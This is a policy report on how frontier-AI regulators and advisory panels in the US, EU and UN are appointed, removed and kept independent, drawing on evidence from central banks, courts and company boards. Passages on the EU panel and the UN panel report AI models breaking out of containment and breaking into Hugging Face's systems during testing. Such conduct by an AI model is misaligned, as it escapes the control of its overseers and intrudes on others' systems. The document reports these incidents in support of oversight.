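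Outsiders could once tell them apart more easily because minority commissioners could publish dissents. The later withdrawal can be called consistent because two Republican commissioners had taken the same position in their 2024 dissents. When the commission cancelled the order, it had no Democratic commissioners who could dissent.

### Three bills for a regulator inside the Commerce Department

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would revive the independent commission model. Each regulator would sit under the secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss at will.

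| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approach | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding standards, and the secretary can block a release |

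The FRONTIER Act is the clearest about who would be in charge. Its first version, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced with Trahan and others in July, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, appointed by the secretary of commerce. According to the summary by Representative Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary would make the rules, receive reports of safety incidents, and license the private organisations that audit developers. The summary's description of the office mentions no fixed term or grounds for removal.

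The Senate would not vote on the appointment either. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints every other under secretary of commerce and the Senate confirms them. The post attributes the difference to a quirk of drafting, and the bill's history supports this. A forerunner, described in the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Representative Trahan's office, gave similar duties to the director of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whom the secretary would also have appointed. The drafters seem to have given the job a grander title but kept the same method of appointment.

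Senate confirmation takes months, so skipping it would let the secretary fill the post quickly, which is useful in a fast-moving field. But it would also remove the public hearing where senators can ask a nominee about shares in AI companies, past employers and enforcement plans. A secretary could then appoint a developer's former lobbyist before anyone outside the department had questioned the candidate.

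The Congressional Research Service describes an old principle that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove that official, unless a statute says otherwise. The secretary could therefore dismiss the under secretary at will. The Supreme Court left open whether the president could dismiss the under secretary directly, but this matters little in practice because the president could tell the secretary to do it and dismiss a secretary who refused.

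In theory, Congress could protect the under secretary from removal more than it can now protect an FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court has twice upheld limits on removing inferior officers appointed by a department head, and it hasn't overruled those decisions. But its more recent cases describe them as an exception for officers with "limited duties" and no policymaking authority. The under secretary would not fit that description, because she would write the national rules for frontier AI. Protecting her from removal would invite a lawsuit, and developers could use the same argument to challenge her rules.

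### What the other two bills leave to the secretary

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, in effect formalising the administration's current approach. The choice of regulator would matter more than under the FRONTIER Act, because whoever grants approvals could favour or punish companies by deciding quickly or slowly. Requiring written reasons and fixed deadlines for decisions would limit that power, even if the regulator lacked tenure.

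Under the SAFE AI Act, the secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep humans involved in AI research. The sponsors announced the outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). They promised strong oversight with due process and "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models, but did not say who would run the regulator or for how long.

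Hashim and colleagues compare the three regulators' powers in detail but do not mention a term or a removal rule for any of them. Sponsors may think these rules can wait, or that *Trump v. Slaughter* has made them pointless. If the final texts do not include them, the ordinary rules for executive officials will apply, and the head of each regulator will serve for as long as the secretary and the president wish.

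The SAFE AI Act's timetable adds to the problem. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law at the start of January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, and a new administration could replace the regulator's first leader a little over six months later, after the next presidential inauguration. Until July 2028, the main federal safeguard would be emergency orders, which depend on a single cabinet member's willingness to issue them.

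All three bills would at least leave stronger state laws in force. Jacobs calls hers "a floor – not a ceiling". No president can dismiss a state attorney general, so a developer that had won over the federal regulator would still have to deal with officials in California or New York. This may be the most secure independence in the proposals, though it depends on states having the staff and expertise to use it.

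### Moving to and from AI companies

Few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them, and most of those who do work for developers or recently did. A regulator needs some of these people, but it also needs them not to spend their time in government thinking about their next job.

The published descriptions of the three bills mention no special limits on such moves. General ethics law would still apply. It bars federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. A senior official who leaves may not lobby her old department for a year. She also may not represent a company on a specific case she handled. But she could take a job at OpenAI or Anthropic immediately and privately advise the company on how the department's officials think.

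Removal at will makes this more worrying. An official who may be out of work next week has more reason to stay on good terms with possible employers than one with six secure years ahead of her. Congress can no longer do much about her job security, but *Trump v. Slaughter* does not address what officials do after leaving. A bill could bar the head of the regulator from taking money from a developer for two years after she leaves, and pay her for some of that time so that the ban does not put off candidates who aren't rich. A much longer ban would probably exclude too many of the people worth hiring.

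The July version of the FRONTIER Act orders the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the companies it audits, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, another post on LessWrong. The GAO investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them.

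So the most secure official in the scheme would be one who can publish reports but cannot issue orders. This fits the Supreme Court's remark that Congress may have independent agencies to assist it. Congress could also ask the GAO to examine the regulator as well as the auditors, and to publish who left for which company, how long approvals took and which investigations closed without explanation. Though such a report could not reinstate a dismissed official, it could supply some of the evidence of capture that minority commissioners' dissents used to provide.

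### The rules Congress can still write

Congress could also take powers away from agencies that have lost their independence. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, accepted that Congress might never have given commissions such broad authority if it had known that presidents would control them. He also recognized that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his own power, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override it. Congress has more room to bargain over an AI regulator because none exists yet. It can decide how much power to grant knowing that the president will control whoever holds it.

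The Congressional Research Service suggests several procedural rules that would probably survive in court, including quorums and supermajority votes. These rules require a commission with several members, which none of the three bills is reported to propose. If a commission had five members, with at most three from one party, and needed four votes to act, the president's party would always need a vote from outside the party. That could restrain a president who wanted to punish an unfriendly developer or excuse a friendly one.

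However, the president could still dismiss the members from the other party and leave their seats empty. If the law required four votes regardless of how many members were in office, the three who remained could not act. If it required four-fifths of those in office, the three could do anything they all agreed on. Congress could address this by requiring four votes only for decisions that benefit a developer, such as approving a model or closing an investigation, and letting a simple majority of the members in office open cases and halt releases. The three remaining members could then restrict AI companies but could not make decisions that benefit them.

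## The European Union's AI bodies and the United Nations panel

The European Union already has a regulator of the kind Congress is still debating. Its AI Office can demand information from companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and can evaluate the models itself. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and has officials instead of members with fixed terms. The relevant membership rules apply to three bodies that advise the office under the EU's AI Act of 2024: a board of member states, a forum of interested groups and a panel of scientists.

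### A board of governments and a forum of interests

Under Article 65 of the Act, each of the 27 member states names one representative to the AI Board for three years and can renew the appointment once. The Act lists no grounds for removing a representative, so a government can presumably replace its own at any time. This makes each representative dependent on one government, but changing a majority of the board would take 14 governments.

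In November 2026 the AI Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair to a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the EU Council's presidency, which passes to another country every six months.

The advisory forum represents companies, campaigners and academics. The Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Five organisations, including the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, have permanent seats. The forum elects two co-chairs, and in November it chose one from a digital-rights group and one from a Portuguese software company (European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum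 holds its second meeting*).

The scientific panel has the most independent-looking membership and the strongest formal role, because it can alert the AI Office to dangerous models.

| | AI Board | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 | 174, plus 5 permanent | 60, the legal maximum |
| Who appoints them | Each member state | The Commission | The Commission |
| Term | Three years | Two years | Two years |
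| Renewal | Once | Once | No limit |
| Replacement | Left to the member state | No rule in the Act | From a reserve list, for the rest of the term |
| Removal | No grounds in the Act | No grounds in the Act | For losing independence or breaching confidentiality |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but appears not to have changed these terms. In November the forum elected its co-chairs for two years, as the original Act prescribes, and the Commission still described the panel's term as a renewable 24 months. Nothing suggests that the amendment changed the board's terms either.

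### How the Commission chose 60 scientists

The Commission invited applications for the panel in June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of scientific impact, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, which ranged from testing models to measuring the computing power used to train them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's detailed rules, calls for one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats. The Commission may leave a country out if that country has no suitable applicant or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

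Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states had pressed for these quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the Act, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced models. He urged the Commission to use the exception freely and to look for people who had tested such models from outside the companies.

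The Commission hardly used the exception. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 49 members from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum, and only Liechtenstein has no member. It is hard to tell how much expertise the panel lost as a result, but it includes specialists of the kind Zenner wanted, such as Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research. Another 11 members come from other countries, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI.

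No rule limits how many members can come from one institution. Three members belong to the same research centre at Cambridge and two more used to, according to the University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel*. One of the three, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its own members on the panel. Members drawn heavily from a few institutions could share the same blind spots, though colleagues may well disagree with one another.

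### Which industry ties the rules allow

During their term, experts may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if the tie could affect their independence. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applies the ban from the day they apply and omits the independence condition.

Both versions are narrower than the Commission's first draft. The ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* records that the draft would have barred "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final rules do not automatically exclude shareholders or former employees, and Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, is a member of the panel. A professor whose university receives money from a developer is probably eligible too, because the contract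 is with the university.

Candidates must declare interests that the rules don't forbid. The declaration form covers the past five years of jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts, seats on decision-making bodies, research funding and expert testimony. It also covers patents, larger shareholdings, and the interests of spouses, children and parents. The Commission publishes the forms of everyone it appoints. A declared interest doesn't by itself disqualify a candidate. Officials can reject her, or appoint her and exclude her from particular meetings, drafting work or votes.

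The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human-rights group, had argued against managing conflicts in this way. Its paper *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), by Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan, said that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. Shrishak and Ryan wanted the Commission to appoint only people without conflicts, and to send any experts with conflicts whom it needed to the advisory forum. They warned that companies could get EU decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a pharmaceutical case from March 2024.

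Zenner took a more relaxed view. He wrote that the best researchers often have some contact with industry through grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this acceptable if enough other members had no such ties and the panel was impartial as a group.

The final rules come closer to Zenner's position. A complete ban would have excluded some of the people who know most about how these models fail. But the ICCL's legal warning is serious, because a court might disregard the panel's overall balance if the expert who drafted an opinion had a stake in the company concerned or in its rival. The Commission can reduce that risk by choosing drafters carefully, and publishing the declarations lets outsiders check whether it has.

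### Leaving the panel

The Commission can dismiss an expert who no longer meets the independence conditions or who breaches confidentiality. This is removal for cause, which US advisers on AI have never had. The call for applications also lets the Commission dismiss members "no longer capable of contributing effectively" to discussions, a looser ground that could cover someone who never attends or someone whom officials find difficult. The regulation does not include this ground, so an expert dismissed on that basis could argue that the Commission had exceeded its powers.

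When a member leaves early, the Commission appoints a replacement for the rest of the term, usually from a reserve list of qualified applicants it did not select the first time. The Commission can fill seats quickly this way, but all 60 terms will still expire together around the start of June 2028.

The regulation has no holdover clause. Under the call, members remain "until the end of their term of office or until replaced", which could mean that they stay on until successors arrive or that the Commission can replace them early. The difference matters because the first selection took almost a year and the reserve list expires with the panel. If the second selection takes as long, the Commission must start it by mid-2027 or renew enough current members to avoid a gap.

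### What happens to an alert

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Members can begin work on an alert without permission. Sending one requires a majority of the whole panel, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are full.

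The AI Office then has two weeks to decide what to do. It may demand information, evaluate the model or ask the company for changes. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert. The office can pause the two-week period by asking the panel for more information.

Only a rapporteur, a member the panel's secretariat has assigned to lead a task, can ask the AI Office to obtain a developer's documents, and a third of the panel must agree. The AI Office and the Commission's research service jointly run the secretariat. The panel also needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt or change its own rules of procedure.

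The Commission explained some of these limits in the regulation's preamble. It wanted a majority vote for alerts because of their possible consequences for the company, and restrictions on documents to protect trade secrets. Both reasons are fair, since a few experts with a grievance could otherwise do a developer real harm.

The secrecy of alerts is harder to defend. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with exceptions for confidential material, but does not mention alerts. In its *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts*, the Future of Life Institute had asked the Commission to publish alerts with the model's and company's names removed. The AI Office could close an alert without the public learning it existed. An expert who revealed confidential details in protest could lose her seat.

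### When the appointer also receives the warnings

The Commission decides who returns to the panel in 2028, and its AI Office decides how to respond to the panel's alerts. The office may not welcome an alert, because it must then either confront a powerful company or take responsibility for ignoring a warning.

The Commission can decline to renew a difficult member instead of dismissing her. The regulation sets no criteria for renewal and doesn't require a reason for refusing it. Members can be renewed any number of times, so they always have another possible term to gain from the Commission. The chair and vice-chair can serve only two terms in those posts, but they could hope to continue as ordinary members. The current Commission's mandate lasts until late 2029, so the officials who handle the first panel's alerts will probably also choose the second panel.

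The Commission also controls the experts' pay. Experts receive fees only for leading or contributing to tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are apparently unpaid when they prepare an alert on their own initiative. Rosenbacke and colleagues test a body's independence by asking who can remove its members and who pays them, and in this case the Commission holds both powers.

The pressure is probably mild. The Commission is not the company under scrutiny, and officials who want to act against a developer may welcome an alert that supports them. Most members are academics who would lose little income if they left. The Commission would also struggle to punish 31 people for voting for an alert, since dropping all of them would be conspicuous. The Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)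 explains, but this rule cannot stop a member from anticipating what the Commission would like.

The danger would grow if the Commission wanted to be lenient with developers, perhaps to attract investment or avoid a trade dispute. Panel members would then have the most reason to keep quiet, just when an independent voice would be most useful. Losing a few votes could block an alert, since one with 30 supporters out of 60 fails.

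The Commission did not choose every part of this design, because Article 68 of the Act already required it to select the experts and the member states had to approve the regulation. The preamble gives no reason for two-year terms, but it says the Commission should set the panel's size for each term according to the expected work and the expertise needed. Short terms fit that aim because they let the Commission bring in new specialists as the technology changes.

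Four-year terms without renewal would serve the same aim if half expired every two years. The Commission could still appoint 30 new experts every second year, and no expert would need to please the Commission to keep a seat. Some good candidates might refuse such a long commitment. A smaller change would be to let the AI Board approve renewals, since the Board does not decide what happens to alerts.

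### The panel's first six months

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. Members then contributed questions to the formal requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked both companies to report every instance in which a model had broken out of containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

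The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed the scope of their initial work on subjects including cyberattacks, manipulation, biological weapons and loss of control, and the AI Office invited them to propose further topics.

By early December the Commission had not announced any alert. The panel may have sent one confidentially, or it may not have needed to because the AI Office was already questioning the two companies. So far the panel and the office have worked toward the same goals. Nobody knows how either would behave if a majority of the experts wanted action and the office did not.

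### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It reviews research on AI's risks and benefits and publishes an annual report, but it has no regulator to alert.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly made the appointments. The Assembly's founding resolution allows no more than two members with the same nationality or the same affiliation. Germany and the United States each have two members, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. A similar limit on affiliation might have kept one of the three Cambridge academics off the EU panel.

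The UN panel is less strict about industry ties than the EU. Its members come from the private sector and governments as well as universities and civil society, as Minkara notes, whereas the EU bars anyone who currently works for an AI provider. This difference is reasonable because the UN panel cannot trigger an investigation of a competitor, though its reports could still influence the rules that a member's employer must follow.

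The Assembly approved the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. Its representative objected to the "non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, as quoted in WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

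The objection about authority is weak because the panel has no authority over any country or company. The complaint about selection is stronger, because Ukraine was worried about one person, a Russian nominee with ties to state institutions, but the Assembly was voting on the whole list. Separate votes would have let governments reject an individual, but governments might also have traded votes for one another's candidates, which could have made the panel more political.

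The UN Scientific Panel on AI has more freedom than the EU's panel in two respects. Its members elect their own co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025), while the Commission appoints the EU panel's chair on the members' recommendation. The UN panel also publishes its warnings. In September 2026 it released *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, a brief on the OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The brief concluded that stopping the models was "no assurance" that people could reliably control AI agents.

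The brief shows that the panel will criticise a leading developer by name. It is weaker evidence of how secure the members' positions are, because OpenAI has no part in appointing them and the governments that do had little reason to object. A report that blamed several of those governments would test that security more. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, after a new secretary-general has replaced Guterres, whose term finishes at the end of 2026.

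Bengio sits on both panels and co-chairs the UN's. If the AI Office closed an alert he had supported, he could still raise the general danger through the UN, but EU confidentiality rules would prevent him from using what he learned from a developer's documents.

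## What central banks, courts and company boards show about terms

It is too early to tell whether two-year terms suit the EU's panel or whether three-year terms suit the UN's, because neither group has completed a term. The other bodies that oversee AI developers are also young, and there are too few to compare statistically. Central banks, international courts and listed companies offer far more evidence, because many people have served in them under different rules and researchers can check what they did.

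### Governors' terms on paper and in practice

Governments often want central banks to set lower interest rates than the banks would choose, especially before an election. Low rates help growth for a while and tend to raise inflation later. Economists therefore treat inflation as a rough sign of whether the bank's governor could resist the government.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, compared up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each central bank's law on 16 criteria, including the length of the governor's term. A term of more than eight years received the highest score, and a term of less than four received zero. They also counted how often the governor actually changed.

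Legal terms were a poor guide to how long central bank governors actually served. Longer legal terms were associated with lower turnover, but the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover. In Argentina the law set a four-year term, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Governors there served about 13 months on average.

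In developing countries, faster turnover of central bank governors went with higher inflation. To stop a few extreme cases from dominating the results, Cukierman and colleagues converted the inflation rate π into D = π/(1+π), the share of its value that money loses in a year. One extra change of governor per year went with a D 0.28 higher.

Suppose a country replaces its central bank governor every five years (0.2 changes a year) and has 10 per cent inflation, which makes D 0.091. In a similar country that replaces its governor every two years (0.5 changes a year), D would be higher by 0.3 × 0.28, or 0.084. D would then be 0.175, which corresponds to inflation of about 21 per cent.

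In industrial countries, turnover was low almost everywhere and did not predict inflation in this way. Industrial countries whose laws gave the central bank more independence had lower inflation, but the limits on lending to the government accounted for the result. The rules on the governor's appointment, dismissal and term added nothing significant, which is evidence against expecting a long term of office to do much by itself.

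Low turnover is also an ambiguous sign of independence, because a governor may keep her job for decades by avoiding conflict. Cukierman and colleagues suspected that turnover signals dependence mainly when governors last less than four or five years, because they are then likely to leave before the government does.

The main weakness of this evidence is that high inflation can also lead to a governor's replacement. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, but also that high inflation predicted turnover. Sturm and de Haan (2001), in *Inflation in Developing Countries*, built a new data set that included the 1990s and found that turnover was often no longer related to inflation once they controlled for other influences. Where the relationship remained, it depended on including countries with very high inflation. *Does High Inflation Cause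 Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) covers 137 countries and concludes that turnover is a poor indicator of independence, because inflation, elections and political instability all make a governor's replacement more likely.

### Why the governor left, and who came next

Vuletin and Zhu (2011), in *Replacing a “Disobedient” Central Bank Governor with a “Docile” One*, distinguished governors who retired on schedule from those whom the president had fired, which a simple count of departures does not do. They found that inflation rose only when a governor left early or when the government chose an ally from its own ranks as the successor. The absence of such a rise after routine turnover is reassuring for bodies that rotate their members on a schedule.

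Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. They classified 38 per cent of the changes as political, using news reports to decide doubtful cases. The share was 48 per cent in emerging markets and 13 per cent in advanced economies.

Governors who left in political changes had served 3.4 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for the rest. Part of that gap comes from the method, because Bolhuis and colleagues treated early removal as one sign of a political change. The economic effects are more informative. After a political change was announced, interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time. Long-term inflation expectations rose only if the new governor also held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to help finance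 the government. These findings depend on the researchers' judgement about which changes were political. Governments may also intervene when the economy is already in trouble, though the researchers tried to control for earlier trends.

Researchers have found almost no relationship between a country's legal protections and how often politics drove a change of governor. One explanation is that politicians who can no longer dismiss a governor take more care over whom they appoint. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, call this a "seesaw effect". They collected data on 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020 and rated each governor's independence from the government using biographies, press coverage and a survey of 262 economists.

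Reforms meant to protect central bank governors did not lead to more independent appointments. Where the central bank was also free to set monetary policy, such reforms were associated with more political appointments. This association was weaker in countries under outside scrutiny because they were joining the EU or borrowing from the International Monetary Fund.

The choice of central bank governor seems to matter. When a governor was rated one standard deviation more independent, inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower and the chance of a sovereign debt crisis was 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and colleagues warn that the cause may run the other way, because governments under financial strain may be keener to appoint a friend. It is harder to explain their market evidence that way, since government bonds gained more in the days around an announcement when the new governor was more independent.

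A government can also remove legal protections before dismissing the officials they cover. In Türkiye, President Erdoğan deleted the governor's five-year term from the central bank law by decree in 2018 and then dismissed three governors between 2019 and 2021, according to Econofact. Inflation rose from an average of 14 per cent in 2017–18 to 63 per cent in 2022–23. Prices were rising in most countries by then, so the dismissals cannot explain all of the increase, but few countries had inflation near 63 per cent.

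A government may be able to weaken a central bank's independence without dismissing its governor. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* points out that a governor can stay in office while the government narrows the bank's legal mandate or makes resistance politically riskier. A count of departures alone would not capture this kind of pressure.

European Central Bank researchers studied 155 central banks over 50 years and found that the independent ones controlled inflation better, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). But independence in that sense covers much more than a term of office.

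### Judges who could not seek another term

Renewal is easier to study at the European Court of Human Rights because the rules changed while judges were serving. The court has one judge from each member state, who always takes part in cases against that state. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could seek another if their own government nominated them. Since then, they have served a single nine-year term.

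A judge who votes for her own government may be trying to keep her job, or she may simply agree with the government that nominated her. Most research on courts cannot separate these explanations. The 2010 change made it possible to do so because it immediately ended the prospect of renewal for sitting judges, whom their governments had chosen under the old rules.

Øyvind Stiansen, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used the European Court of Human Rights' change to non-renewable terms to study whether the prospect of renewal affects impartiality. Judges favoured their home states significantly less in their votes once they could not seek another term. In an early account of the project, *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen had seen a reason to expect no effect, since a government could reward a loyal judge with some other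 post.

This is the best evidence on any of the membership rules, because it comes close to an experiment. But judges' terms became longer when they became non-renewable, so the two effects are hard to separate completely. The bias was also narrow to begin with. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* (Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, 2022), which Stiansen co-wrote, reviews 24 international courts and notes that Strasbourg judges go easier on the state that nominated them but do not otherwise vote in its interest.

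*Judicial independence and impartiality* (Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy, 2023) examines separate opinions, which judges write to add to a judgment or disagree with it. After the change to single terms, judges wrote more of these opinions. More of the opinions criticised the judge's own state, and fewer defended it. Judges on single terms were also more likely to describe a violation as part of a systemic problem. For AI oversight, the effect on opinions may matter more than any effect on votes, since many AI bodies have no binding vote but can explain in public what a developer is doing wrong.

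Stiansen's worry about other rewards still applies. The Council of Europe's *Information note on the terms of office of judges* (2025) gives the birth dates of the judges under the court's newest rules. Of the 15 then in office, nine will be under 60 when their terms end. Most of them will presumably want another job, and their home government is an obvious employer for a lawyer with a career in public service.

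Judges on the EU's Court of Justice serve renewable terms. Hermansen and Naurin, in *Shaping the bench*, found that governments considered both a judge's ideology and her influence when deciding on renewal. Governments tended to keep influential judges when the court openly gave its important positions to selected judges. Renewal can therefore reward hard work, and Hermansen and Naurin say their results challenge the usual view of renewable terms. However, one result seems to support that view, because governments managed to replace judges whose ideology they disliked even though the court's judges vote in secret.

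Larsson and colleagues see independence and accountability as a direct trade-off, and they don't take a side. This view is right for courts, because states may reasonably want some say over how judges develop the law. It is less persuasive when an AI developer appoints its own overseer, because the developer has no comparable claim to hold that overseer to account.

### Judges who stayed after their terms expired

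There is much less evidence on holdover. It shows fairly clearly what happens to a court without holdover, but very little about how people behave while holding over.

Two international bodies failed because states could block appointments. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, chose its members by consensus. From 2016 the United States refused to agree to new appointments or renewals, and as terms expired the body shrank until it could no longer work. Zimbabwe similarly blocked appointments to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, which became unable to accept new complaints. Larsson and colleagues suggest keeping judges in office until someone replaces them, as the statute of the EU's Court of Justice does. They also mention election by majority, which prevents a single state from blocking appointments. Twelve of the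 24 courts they reviewed relied on consensus or on direct appointment by states.

Judges on the European Court of Human Rights stay until their successors arrive, sometimes years after their terms end. A Council of Europe note from February 2025 lists four judges who were still sitting after their terms had expired. The judge from Bosnia and Herzegovina was more than three years past the end of his term. A Polish judge who joined in 2012 did not leave until 2024.

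The court kept its judges, but holdover gave governments back some of the influence that the 2010 change had removed. A government proposes three candidates for each seat, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elects one. A government that likes its current judge can delay its list or send one so weak that the Assembly rejects it, while one that dislikes its judge can send a list quickly. A judge who is holding over may therefore be more careful, as American courts have assumed about officials in the same position. This is plausible, but there is little data behind it. A researcher could test it by comparing judges' votes before and after their terms expire, much as Stiansen did with renewal.

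### Long service on company boards

Holdover at the European Court of Human Rights unintentionally lengthens some judges' service. Many company directors serve for decades by choice, and researchers have asked when more experience stops helping.

*Zombie board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) studied how long directors had served on the boards of US companies. An earlier version used data on 2,158 large and medium-sized companies from 1998 to 2010, according to Chief Executive's *Why 9 Years Is a Lucky Number for Board Director Tenure*. Company value rose with the outside directors' average tenure up to about nine years, then fell. Huang's *Zombie Boards* reported the same pattern for the quality of takeovers, financial reports and other decisions.

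Over time, a director learns the business, including which questions to ask and which of management's figures to doubt. She also grows closer to the managers, and more of the decisions she is supposed to question are ones she approved herself. Her learning slows after the start, but she keeps growing closer to the managers, so at some point another year on the board does more harm than good.

Companies do not choose their directors' length of service at random. A powerful chief executive may keep friendly directors for years and also run the company badly, which would produce the second half of the curve even if long service did no harm. To address this, Huang and Hilary looked at companies where an outside director had died suddenly. Share prices rose when the death moved the board's average service towards the best level and fell when the death moved it away. The test is clever, but sudden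 deaths are rare and share prices reflect only what investors believe.

The UK Corporate Governance Code lists more than nine years on the board among the things that may compromise a director's independence, and a company that still considers such a director independent has to explain why. The Code applies nine years to each director, whereas Huang and Hilary's curve uses the board's average. If every director leaves after exactly nine years and departures are evenly spaced, the average service on the board at any moment is four and a half years. Directors would have to stay for 18 years to bring the average to nine. The case for a nine-year limit therefore has to rest on independence, because the research doesn't support the limit and, taken literally, suggests that it makes boards too inexperienced.

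### Changing the auditor

Auditors are a closer match for AI overseers than directors are, because an auditor checks the company that pays it. Italy has long required listed companies to change their audit firm after nine years. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) examined fees, working hours and the quality of reported earnings around each change.

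Outgoing auditors did not reduce their effort in their last year. New auditors worked more hours than normal in their first year and charged less, but later raised their fees by more than the discount. Audited earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years. The study therefore found drawbacks to compulsory rotation, but it is less able to detect the benefit, because every listed company in Italy faced the same rule and nobody knows what auditors would have overlooked if they had stayed for 20 years.

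If new members of an oversight body also needed three years to become fully effective, roughly a third of the members would still be learning at any time under evenly staggered nine-year terms. That share would rise to half with six-year terms, and to all members with three-year terms and no renewal.

### Staggered boards

Staggered terms on company boards have been debated the longest, mostly over whether they make a company less valuable by protecting its directors from shareholders. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen compared US companies in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) and found that those with staggered boards had a lower market value relative to their assets. The link was stronger when the staggering was in the company's charter, which shareholders cannot change on their own, than when it was in the bylaws. Huang cites their work in *Zombie board* (2013) to support the point that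 staggering can itself let directors put their own interests first.

*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) tracked companies over several decades as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. It found no sign that adopting one reduced a company's value. Value rose after adoption at companies that invested heavily in innovation or depended on close relationships with staff, customers or suppliers.

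Studies of staggered boards disagree largely because some compare different companies and others follow the same company over time. If poorly performing companies are more likely to stagger their boards, perhaps because they fear a takeover, then staggered companies will look worse even if staggering does no harm. Following the same company over time removes much of that problem. But a company may choose to change its board just as its prospects are changing for other reasons, so neither method settles whether staggering does harm.

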